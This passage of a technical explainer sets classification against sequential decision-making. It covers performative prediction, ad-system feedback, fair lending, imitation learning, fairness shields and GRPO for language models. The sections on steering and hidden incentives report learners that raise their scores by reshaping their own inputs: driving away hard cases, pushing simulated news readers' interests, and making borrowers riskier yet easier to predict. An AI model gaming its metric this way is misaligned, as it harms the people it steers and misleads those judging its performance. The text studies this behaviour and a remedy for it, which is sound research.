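The best decision can also depend on earlier results. Suppose the agent can buy a second, independent test of the same quality for 0.02, and γ is 1. After a positive result, the leaf is diseased with probability 0.86, and a second test raises the chance of a correct label to 0.90, so it is worth buying. After a negative result, "healthy" would remain the more likely label whatever the second test showed, so the agent should not buy it.

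*Datum-Wise Classification* (2011), by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, uses this kind of MDP to choose features separately for each input. They show that finding the best policy is equivalent to minimising the classification loss plus a penalty on the number of features used. They estimate the value of each action with a linear function, which limits performance. *Classification with Costly Features using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Janisch, Pevny and Lisy, replaces the linear function with a neural network.

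*Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) turns classification into a genuinely sequential task with a small change. It starts with an MDP in which the next example is equally likely to be any in the dataset, whatever label the agent chooses, and adds actions that compare one feature of the current example with a threshold. These tests earn less than a correct label, so the agent has to decide when it knows enough to choose one. A policy that uses only the test results is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in a label.

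Such a policy must ignore the features it hasn't tested, which makes the problem partially observable and the policy hard to learn. Kohler and colleagues tried an existing method on five tiny tasks, each with 16 examples and solvable with two questions per example. The method didn't reliably find the best tree. They prove that solving a fully observable problem instead is enough.

### Two meanings of "reduction"

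Classification is a special case of an MDP in the sense that every classification task, with a suitable reward, meets the definition. An MDP algorithm may or may not be a good way to solve classification tasks.

Barto and Dietterich point out that any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by treating smaller losses as larger rewards, but they see no clear reason to do this, since it makes the problem harder. The experiment with biographies fits this view, because hiding the labels and rewarding correct guesses left the best classifier the same but made it harder to find.

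They also write that there is generally no way to convert a reinforcement learning task into a supervised one. A supervised learner has to predict outputs for inputs from a fixed distribution, while a reinforcement learner has to find the choice that yields the most reward. But a reinforcement learning algorithm can use supervised learning as a component. Foster and Rakhlin describe SquareCB, a contextual bandit algorithm that trains a supervised model to predict the reward of each action and then applies a separate rule for exploring. They list Uber and Expedia among the companies that have used it or its exploration rule.

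For tasks with many steps, Langford and Zadrozny (2005) proved a quantitative link between a policy's expected total reward and the accuracy of classifiers on a series of smaller problems derived from the task. The original task is still not classification, because its inputs are the situations the agent reaches, which depend on its earlier actions.

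## When predictions change what comes next

The label with the highest immediate reward is the best one as long as labels do not affect later inputs. In many classifiers in use, they do. A bank's loan decision changes the applicant's finances before the next application, and a news site's choice of top story influences which readers come back.

### Steering towards easy inputs

For the two inputs from earlier, the correct label is 1 with probability 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. Now suppose the next input depends on the classifier's last label. It is $x_1$ with probability 0.95 after label 1 and 0.2 after label 0. The environment is still memoryless, but the agent's actions now affect which input comes next.

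The Bayes classifier labels $x_1$ as 1 and $x_2$ as 0. If $w$ is the long-run share of $x_1$, then

$$w = 0.95w + 0.2(1 - w)$$

so $w = 0.8$, and the long-run accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. A classifier that always answers 1 does better.

| Classifier | Share of $x_1$ | Accuracy on $x_1$ | Accuracy on $x_2$ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
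| Always 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.875** |

Always answering 1 is a worse way to label $x_2$, but $x_2$ then makes up only 5% of the inputs instead of 20%.

The discount factor now matters too. Giving $x_2$ the label 1 lowers immediate accuracy by 0.2 and raises the chance that $x_1$ comes next by 0.75. If the classifier always outputs 1, the value of $x_1$ is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 higher than that of $x_2$. Label 1 is therefore the better choice for $x_2$ when γ × 0.75 × 0.5 > 0.2, or γ > 8/15 (about 0.53).

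Test sets also become unreliable. Suppose an analyst tests the Bayes classifier on records collected while the classifier that always answers 1 was in use. Since 95% of the recorded inputs are $x_1$, the Bayes classifier scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.885. This is higher than the current classifier's 0.875, so the analyst switches to the Bayes classifier, and accuracy falls to 0.84.

Whether 0.875 is an improvement depends on the classifier's purpose. If the inputs are patients and $x_2$ represents those who are hard to diagnose, a clinic could raise its accuracy by driving those patients away.

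### Ad placement at Bing

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes this kind of feedback in the Bing search engine's advertising system. A statistical model estimates the probability that a user will click on each ad in each position. The system multiplies this estimate by the advertiser's bid to decide which ads to show and where. The estimates therefore affect which ads users can click on, whether users come back, how much advertisers bid and what data the next model trains on.

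Records from such a system are hard to interpret. Bottou and colleagues counted clicks on the *second* ad in two groups of 2,000 result pages, one where the model's estimate for the top ad was low and one where it was high.

| Estimate for top ad | All pages | Pages with a low estimate for second ad | Pages with a high estimate for second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

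Across all pages, a strong top ad seems to help the second one, but within each kind of page it seems to hurt. This is probably because people who search for something to buy click more on every ad, and their searches raise both estimates. This kind of reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*.

A new model that took the top ad into account would probably be more accurate. But Bottou and colleagues expect it to lower the estimates for second ads on commercial searches, which would move some of these ads to the less visible sidebar and so lose clicks and money. They did not measure this loss, and they warn that unknown factors could reverse the conclusion. A live experiment would give better evidence, but it typically takes a couple of months, and splitting both users and advertisers into separate groups at once is probably impossible.

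### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models that change their own data. If a model with parameters θ ("theta") leads to the data distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, its *performative risk* is its expected loss on that distribution:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so that retraining on this data gives the same model.

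In the steering example, always answering 1 is optimal but not stable. Someone who keeps retraining on fresh data will settle on the Bayes classifier, which is stable but performs worse. More data won't correct this, because the probability of each label given the input never changes.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, retraining moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25.

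| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads, $X = 1$ | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right. The optimal model's predictions overstate the coin's bias, but they also make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, and this benefit outweighs the error.

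Perdomo and colleagues point out that any problem of this kind can also be written as a reinforcement learning or contextual bandit problem. Their version is simpler because it assumes the same model always produces the same distribution. In the steering example, that distribution is the long-run distribution of inputs, so the theory leaves out the steps in which the inputs adjust to a new classifier.

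### When retraining settles down

Retraining does not always converge. Suppose a model forecasts how crowded a road will be, from 0 to 1, and drivers react to the forecast. Everyone avoids the road if the forecast is at least ½, so the outcome is 0, and everyone takes it if the forecast is lower, so the outcome is 1. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. It never produces ½, the forecast with the lowest squared error.

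Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

- If two models are a distance $d$ apart, their data distributions are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart. The distance between distributions is the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance by which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of change in the model or the data.
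- The loss is *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least α everywhere. (Perdomo and colleagues write γ for this rate.)

A change of $d$ in the model then moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$, which moves the gradient by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$, which moves the best new model by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\alpha$. Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together if

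$$\varepsilon < \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The rest of the proof is like the argument that value iteration converges. If any one of the conditions is dropped, retraining can fail. In ordinary supervised learning, strong convexity mainly makes training faster. Here, without strong convexity, retraining can go back and forth forever, no matter how weak the feedback is.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the theorem with these three conditions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) makes some progress on the third step of the argument. It proves, in a slightly different setting, that retraining can tolerate somewhat stronger feedback if it uses the last two rounds instead of only the latest one. Using two rounds multiplies the shrinking factor by √3/2, about 0.87. Using up to five rounds is at least as good as using one,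 but the guarantee gets weaker after that.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable model lies within a distance of $2L\varepsilon/\alpha$ of every optimal one, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This distance is small when feedback is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that even when retraining converges, the unique stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

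A small example shows how this can happen. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome be $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and let the loss be

$$\ell(z; \theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}z^2$$

The first term penalises inaccurate predictions and the second rewards outcomes far from zero. Each round of retraining takes $z$ as given, so the second term has no effect and retraining sets θ equal to $z$. Starting from 1, θ moves to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42, and eventually approaches 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is lowest at 1 and −1 and highest at 0, so every round of retraining makes the model worse. Both α and β are 1, so the convergence condition holds. The bound on the distance is 1.5, which is more than the distance from 0 to either end of the range.

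### Training methods that favour steering

A supervised learner that fits each label separately doesn't steer in the two-input example, even though steering would raise its accuracy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* when the learner doesn't act on it. They found that changing the training method can make a learner act on a hidden incentive, even if the loss or reward stays the same.

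The change they studied most is *population-based training*, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner may look only one step ahead, but the results used to select among them include the effects of their earlier actions.

They tested this with two simple tasks. In the first task, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting this high raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to at least 1.25 now, but makes the first number easier to predict later.

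In the second task, an agent plays the *prisoner's dilemma* against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. Because the discount factor is 0, only the current reward counts, so the agent should always defect, even though this earns −0.5 per step and always cooperating would earn 0.

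With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests, showing almost no steering or cooperation. With population-based training and large populations, they often steered in the first task and cooperated in the second. More frequent selection also made both behaviors more common.

This can also happen without selection. Krueger and colleagues ran *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with a discount factor γ of 0 and no population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its actions mostly receives −0.5 when it defects, because it has usually just defected, and 0 when it cooperates, because it has usually just cooperated. It can therefore overrate cooperation even when it gives no weight to future rewards. Setting γ to 0 does not guarantee that an agent ignores its influence on later inputs.

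Their remedy is *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that one learner's influence on later inputs benefits another learner. The two-input example shows why this can work. Suppose the Bayes classifier and the classifier that always answers 1 each have their own stream of inputs. Their accuracies are 0.84 and 0.875, so selection favours the second. If they swap streams after every input, the Bayes classifier's inputs always follow a label of 1, and its accuracy rises to 0.885. The other classifier's inputs follow the Bayes classifier's labels, and its accuracy falls to about 0.856, so selection now favours the Bayes classifier.

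In the two test tasks, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news site. There, showing a user an article increases that type of user's interest in its topic, and users whose interests match the top article become more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with and without population-based training in 20 trials each. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the whole audience.

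Recommendations change users by design in the simulation, so any method was certain to cause some change. The evidence for steering is that, at accuracies above 60%, learners from population-based training caused more change than ordinary learners with the same accuracy. At low accuracies, they caused less. The simulation does not measure how large these effects are on real news sites.

### Lending and credit scores

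*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens to people's credit scores when a bank follows a fairness rule. In the paper's model, the bank sets a minimum score for a loan for each of two groups. A borrower's score goes up after repayment and down after a default, and people without a loan keep their score.

Suppose that if a borrower repays a loan, the bank gains 1 and the borrower's score rises by 75, and if the borrower defaults, the bank loses 5 and the score falls by 150.

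| Chance of repayment | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.4 | +52.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | +18.75 |
| 0.60 | −1.4 | −15 |

The bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 5/6, but a loan raises the borrower's expected score whenever this probability is above 2/3. A bank that only maximises profit therefore turns away some people who would benefit. If a fairness rule makes it lend more to a disadvantaged group, the group's average score first rises. Once the bank lends to people whose repayment probability is below 2/3, each extra loan lowers the average, and enough of these loans leave the group worse off than if the bank had not lent to it.

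Liu and colleagues compared two fairness rules. The first requires the bank to accept the same share of each group, and the second requires the same share of those in each group who would repay. They proved that either rule can raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's average score. In some cases the first rule lowers it but the second does not. Under a mild assumption, which the example satisfies, maximising profit alone never lowers the score. Experiments with credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory. If the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, the rules do harm in fewer cases.

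The model covers only one round of lending, so it cannot show whether harm would build up or fade. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites simulations by D'Amour and colleagues (2020) as further evidence that policies that look fair on fixed data may not stay fair over time.

Valdrighi and colleagues ask the opposite question, whether a fairer policy can also be better for the bank. Their reasoning resembles the steering example. The bank expects to lose almost nothing now on each loan to someone just below the break-even point, but those who repay come back with higher scores and are then profitable customers. The profit from these customers can therefore cover the losses from lowering the threshold slightly.

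They tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants based on the same credit data, 88% of them white and 12% Black. The bank's objective combined profit with fairness, defined as reducing the rejection rate of the group with more rejections. Fairness had a weight between 0 and 1, and at 0 only profit counted. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 and a rejection by 50. For each size of the score increase after repayment, they found a weight below which some fairer policy was better for the bank or the applicants and worse for neither.

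| Increase after repayment | Weights below this are too low | Minimum score for Black applicants at this weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

With a weight of 0, the minimum score for Black applicants was about 655. The minimum for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases.

The result depends on the definition of fairness. When fairness meant equal rejection rates, the best policies also raised the minimum score for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at a weight near 0.4. Because white applicants are the majority, the lost business exceeded the gains, and the bank's later results were best at a weight of 0.

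A further experiment shows how a bank can seem to perform better because its applicants have become less likely to repay. Suppose scores never rise, a default lowers them, and the bank's aim is to predict repayment correctly. Applicants with a repayment probability of 0.5 are the hardest to classify. If the bank rejects them, they return with the same probability, and its predictions about them will be right half the time. If it lends to them, half will default, and a default might lower their repayment probability to 0.1. The bank can then reject those who defaulted and be right 90% of the time, which raises its average accuracy for the whole group from 0.5 to 0.7. In the simulation, too, small increases in the fairness weight improved later accuracy while making Black applicants less likely to repay. When Valdrighi and colleagues measured profit and loss on loans instead of accuracy, this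 improvement disappeared.

Both studies use real score distributions but assume how scores respond to loans. The 2026 study also covers only one round of change. It therefore shows that a trade-off between fairness and profit found in past data can disappear, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Copying an expert

*Imitation learning* trains an agent to copy an expert from records of what the expert did. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a classifier on these records, with the states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The classifier then acts in the environment on its own.

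The records contain only states the expert reached. Suppose a classifier copies a careful driver and is wrong in 1% of the recorded states. On the road, its first mistake takes the car towards the verge, where the careful driver never went. If the classifier has learned nothing about such states, every later action may be wrong too.

If each mistake spoils all the remaining steps, then with a 1% error rate the probability that step $t$ goes wrong is $1 - 0.99^t$. For a small error rate $\varepsilon$, the expected number of wrong steps in a run of $H$ steps is about $\varepsilon H^2/2$, compared with $\varepsilon H$ in ordinary classification. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this quadratic growth.

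The algorithm DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing data. It lets the classifier act, asks the expert what to do in the states the classifier reaches, adds these answers to the training data, and retrains. After several rounds the data include states near the verge, labelled with the action that leads back to the road. Suppose the classifier now acts correctly with probability 0.8 after a mistake.

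| Steps | Ordinary classification | No recovery after a mistake | Recovery with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 1.23 |

These are expected numbers of wrong steps. With recovery, errors again grow in proportion to the number of steps. But DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions about new situations. It also cannot help if mistakes are permanent, as in the combination lock, where one wrong action ends the episode and the expert has no way back to demonstrate.

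Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revise this account for behaviour cloning with *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Summed over a run, log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose all of the expert's actions in that run, so it measures the fit to whole runs.

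Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 candidate policies, all deterministic, and one of them is the expert's. Log loss is infinite for any candidate that disagrees with the expert even once in the recorded runs. If a candidate would disagree somewhere in at least 0.5% of runs, the probability that it matches the expert throughout 2,000 recorded runs is at most 0.995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates does so is below 5%. So with at least 95% probability, every remaining candidate goes wrong in fewer than 0.5% of runs, however long the runs are. If a mistake spoils the whole run, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most 0.005$H$, which is 0.5 for 100 steps.

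This is consistent with the quadratic formula, which holds the error rate per step fixed. Longer recorded runs contain more labelled steps, so with the same number of runs, the error rate per step falls as $H$ grows. The argument assumes that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly and that the same rule applies at every step. If each step needs its own rule, the number of candidates multiplies with every step, and the bound grows quadratically with $H$ again.

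### Fairness limits that depend on past decisions

Past decisions can matter even when they don't affect the inputs, as in the earlier example of a limit on the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) show how to compute a shield that meets such a limit at the lowest expected cost. They assume that applicants always come from the same distribution. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of overriding it.

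The cost can reflect the classifier's confidence. Suppose there are four applicants, and the two groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 0.5 at the end. The classifier has accepted the first two applicants, one from group $a$ and one from group $b$. The third comes from group $a$, and the classifier recommends rejection.

If the shield follows the classifier and rejects the third applicant, group $a$'s acceptance rate is 0.5 and group $b$'s is 1. If the last applicant is also from group $a$, the shield will then have to accept them, because a rejection would leave the rates at 1/3 and 1, which breaks the limit. If the groups are equally likely, the classifier recommends rejecting 40% of group $a$, and an override costs 1, the expected cost of rejecting the third applicant is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. If the shield accepts the third applicant instead, either decision on the fourth will meet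 the limit.

The shield should therefore override the third recommendation if this costs less than 0.2, as it might for a borderline case. But if the first two decisions had been rejections, the shield could follow the third recommendation without incurring a later cost.

In general, let $v(\tau)$ be the lowest expected cost of the remaining overrides after the trace τ. At the end of the run, $v$ is 0 if the rates meet the limit and infinite if they do not. Before that,

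$$v(\tau) = \sum_{x} \mu(x) \cdot \min\big\{ v(\tau, \text{agree}),\; c(x) + v(\tau, \text{override}) \big\}$$

where μ is the distribution of inputs to the shield and $c(x)$ is the cost of an override. This is a Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards. The infinite cost at the end ensures that the shield never lets a run reach a point from which it might miss the limit, provided that a shield which always meets the limit exists.

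Computing $v$ for every trace would be impossible. Each step has eight possible combinations of group, recommendation and decision, so there are 8¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, traces of 100 steps. But the cost of the remaining overrides depends on the past only through four counters, which record how many people from each group have applied and how many of them the shield has accepted. In runs of up to 100 steps, these counters can take about 4.6 million combinations of values. Cano and colleagues needed about one second and 30 megabytes of memory to compute such a shield. With the counters as the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and a memoryless policy is again enough.

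In the tests mentioned earlier, 44% of runs without a shield broke the limit on acceptance rates. For *equal opportunity*, which compares acceptance rates only among people whose correct label is "accept", 65% of runs of 75 decisions broke the limit without a shield, and none did with one. Some of the classifiers had been trained to be fair, but such training works on average and does not guarantee fairness in each short run.

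The cost in accuracy varied widely. With a limit of 0.1 and ordinary training, it was as follows.

| Dataset and groups | Equal acceptance rates, points lost | Equal opportunity, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), gender | 1.9 | 11.7 |
| Bank marketing, age | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| German credit, gender | 0.5 | 54.4 |

A loss of 54 percentage points would make a classifier useless for most purposes, so a guarantee for every run can be very expensive.

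Organisations often have to meet a limit repeatedly, for example at the end of each year, counting all decisions so far. Reusing the same shield each year is not always enough. Suppose that in the first year a company accepts 1 of 10 applicants from group $a$ and 4 of 40 from group $b$, and in the second year 36 of 40 from group $a$ and 9 of 10 from group $b$. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal in each year, at 10% and then 90%. But over both years together, group $a$'s rate is 74% and group $b$'s is 26%. This is Simpson's paradox, as in the advertising data.

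Cano and colleagues tried three ways to deal with this, in simulations of ten periods with 50 decisions each.

| Method | Runs within the limit, acceptance rates | Runs within the limit, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the same shield | 95.7% | 100% |
| Keep each group's rate within a fixed range | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| Compute a new shield each period from the full counts | 100% | 100% |

The second method has a stronger guarantee than the first, but only if enough people from both groups apply in every period. When this condition fails, the shield stops intervening, which explains the method's poor results. The third method's guarantee also has a condition, which only about half of the runs for equal opportunity met. The theorem therefore explains only part of the third method's perfect record on equal opportunity, and the rest is an experimental finding.

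All these shields rely on the assumption that decisions do not affect who applies next. Lending decisions do affect this, so a bank would face both problems at once. Cano and colleagues note that their recursion could handle this if the distribution μ depended on the trace, but they leave the details to future work. If that dependence goes beyond the four counters, the shield's state has to include more of the past, which increases the computation.

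## Language models: classification in training, an MDP in use

Training a language model starts like behaviour cloning. The model learns to copy recorded text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Later it writes its own text, and each token it picks becomes part of the text it has to continue.

### Predicting text that already exists

In *pretraining*, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in a large text corpus. Suppose the corpus contains "7 × 8 = 56" and every digit is one token. After "7 × 8 =", the model gives 5 a probability of 0.8 and 6 a probability of 0.2. The corpus then supplies the 5, and the model predicts what follows "7 × 8 = 5". It would get the same input even if it had put nearly all its probability on 6. Researchers call this *teacher forcing*, because the true text always overrides the model's prediction.

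Teacher forcing makes the environment action-independent, because the next token depends on the earlier tokens but never on the model's predictions. If the observation is a single token, the environment is not memoryless, since what follows a given token, such as 5, also depends on the tokens before it. Using the whole prefix as the observation makes the environment memoryless. If the trainer also draws a document and a position at random for each example, the environment is trace-independent, and the task is ordinary classification with prefixes as inputs and next tokens as labels. Real training covers all the positions in a document together, so the examples are not independent, but the predictions still don't affect which examples come next.

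Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the pretraining objective as maximising the average over the corpus of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ are the tokens of a text and θ stands for the model's parameters. The learner has full feedback, because it sees the true token every time. The best forecast for a prefix is the true distribution of the token that follows it, and no discount factor can change that. *Supervised fine-tuning*, the usual next stage, applies the same objective to prompts paired with good responses, and counts only the response tokens.

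### Two MDPs for writing

When the model writes, nothing corrects its choices. If it picks 4 after "7 × 8 = 5", it has to continue from "7 × 8 = 54", which may not appear in the corpus. The system trained to copy a driver had the same problem after drifting towards the verge.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, set out two ways to model this stage as an MDP. In the *token-level MDP*, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition function simply appends one to the other:

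$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \text{ is } s \text{ followed by } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the prompt is "7 × 8 =" and the right response consists of three tokens: 5, 6 and an end-of-response marker. A right answer earns a reward of 1 at the end, and γ is 1, as is usual for language models.

| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 8 = | 5 | 0 |
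| 2 | 7 × 8 = 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 × 8 = 56 | end | 1 |

The environment is deterministic, so all the randomness after the prompt comes from the model. The state has to contain the whole text because the reward depends on it. If the state contained only the last token, the next state would still be the token the model picks, but the state and action wouldn't determine the reward. Ending the response after a 6 would earn 1 if the text were 56 and 0 if it were 46.

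In the *response-level MDP*, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after one step. If prompts arrive independently of earlier responses, this is a contextual bandit. It has a very large number of actions, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion different three-token sequences.

Suppose the model picks 5 as the first digit with probability 0.8 and 6 otherwise. After a 5, it picks 6 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise, and it always ends the response after two digits. It therefore answers correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The expected reward and the value of the prompt are both 0.72 in either MDP. The token-level MDP also has the states "7 × 8 = 5", with value 0.9, and "7 × 8 = 56", with value 1, which the response-level MDP lacks.

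### From GRPO to filtered fine-tuning

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular training methods treat the token-level MDP as a contextual bandit because they assume that the state is just the sequence of actions so far and spread each response's reward evenly over its tokens.

Their main target is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and has a verifier mark each one right or wrong. The *advantage* of response $i$ compares its reward $r_i$ with those of the group:

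$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses are right, each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO then maximises the average over groups of

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \min\big\{\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}) A_i\big\}$$

minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Here $n$ is the size of the group, $L_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping limits how far an update can profit from changing this ratio.

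Samineni and colleagues simplify the objective in four steps:

1. They drop the penalty, because earlier work found that it had little effect.
2. They assume that the ratios stay within the clipping range, so clipping changes nothing.
3. They move $A_i$ outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for all of them.
4. They separate the right responses, which all have the same advantage $A^+$, from the wrong ones, which all have $A^-$.

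The gradient of the remaining objective raises the log probability of every token in the right responses and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning also raises the log probability of good responses, so Samineni and colleagues call GRPO a form of *filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model generates responses, a verifier sorts them into right and wrong, and the model trains on them before generating more.

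They compared GRPO with versions of this fine-tuning that give all responses equal weight, using two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved in GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, where the model has to combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
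|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.7 | 0.1 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuning, right responses | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning, wrong responses | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

On GSM8K, fine-tuning on both kinds of response scores within two points of GRPO, about the size of the sampling error with 1,000 test problems. Results for two larger models are also close. Fine-tuning scores 83.7% and GRPO 82.4% on a model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuning scores 91.5% and GRPO 92.1% on one with 8 billion.

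Other results fit the claim less well. On Countdown, the larger model in the table scores 5.5 points higher with GRPO, which is more than the choice of test problems would normally explain. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K and tested on harder problems scored 49.4% with fine-tuning but only 34.0% with GRPO, below its 40.8% before training. Determining whether these gaps come from the methods or from chance would require repeated training runs.

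The close results are also less surprising given that the fine-tuning in these experiments is essentially GRPO without the penalty and with fixed weights. It keeps the probability ratios, the clipping and the rule that groups with only right or only wrong responses have no effect. It is also "supervised" only in a loose sense, because the model gets only bandit feedback. The verifier marks the sampled responses but supplies no right answers, which may explain the zeros for training on wrong responses alone. Lowering the probability of one wrong answer to a Countdown problem gives little information about which of the many others is right.

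### Testing the two assumptions

The state definition allows a response to be treated as a single action, as in a bandit problem. The environment only appends tokens, so choosing them one by one can produce exactly the same distributions over responses as choosing a whole response at once.

The same is true of a maze with a fixed starting point and no randomness, where a complete route could count as a single action. But few people would solve a maze by trying whole routes, because different routes pass through the same junctions, and what an agent learns about a junction is useful for every route through it. In the token-level MDP, two different texts never lead to the same state, so the states form a tree, as they do whenever the state is the entire history. What a model learns about "7 × 8 = 5" therefore helps with other texts only if the network generalises.

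So the state definition makes values inside a response harder to learn, but they still exist. Using the example's values of 0.72, 0.9 and 1, we can measure how much each token changes the expected reward and compare this with even credit. Even credit here is the reward minus 0.72, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation for simplicity.

| Response | Even credit, each token | Change at first digit | Change at second digit | Change at end |
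|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | +0.28 | +0.18 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 54 | −0.72 | +0.18 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 6, then anything | −0.72 | −0.72 | 0 | 0 |

In the response 54, even credit penalises the correct 5 as heavily as the incorrect 4. But 90% of responses that start with 5 are right, so the average credit for starting with 5 is 0.9 × 0.28 − 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.18, which equals the change in value. For the second digit after a 5, even credit is too high by 0.18 whether the digit is 6 or 4. This doesn't affect the average update either, because the probabilities of the possible digits must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise.

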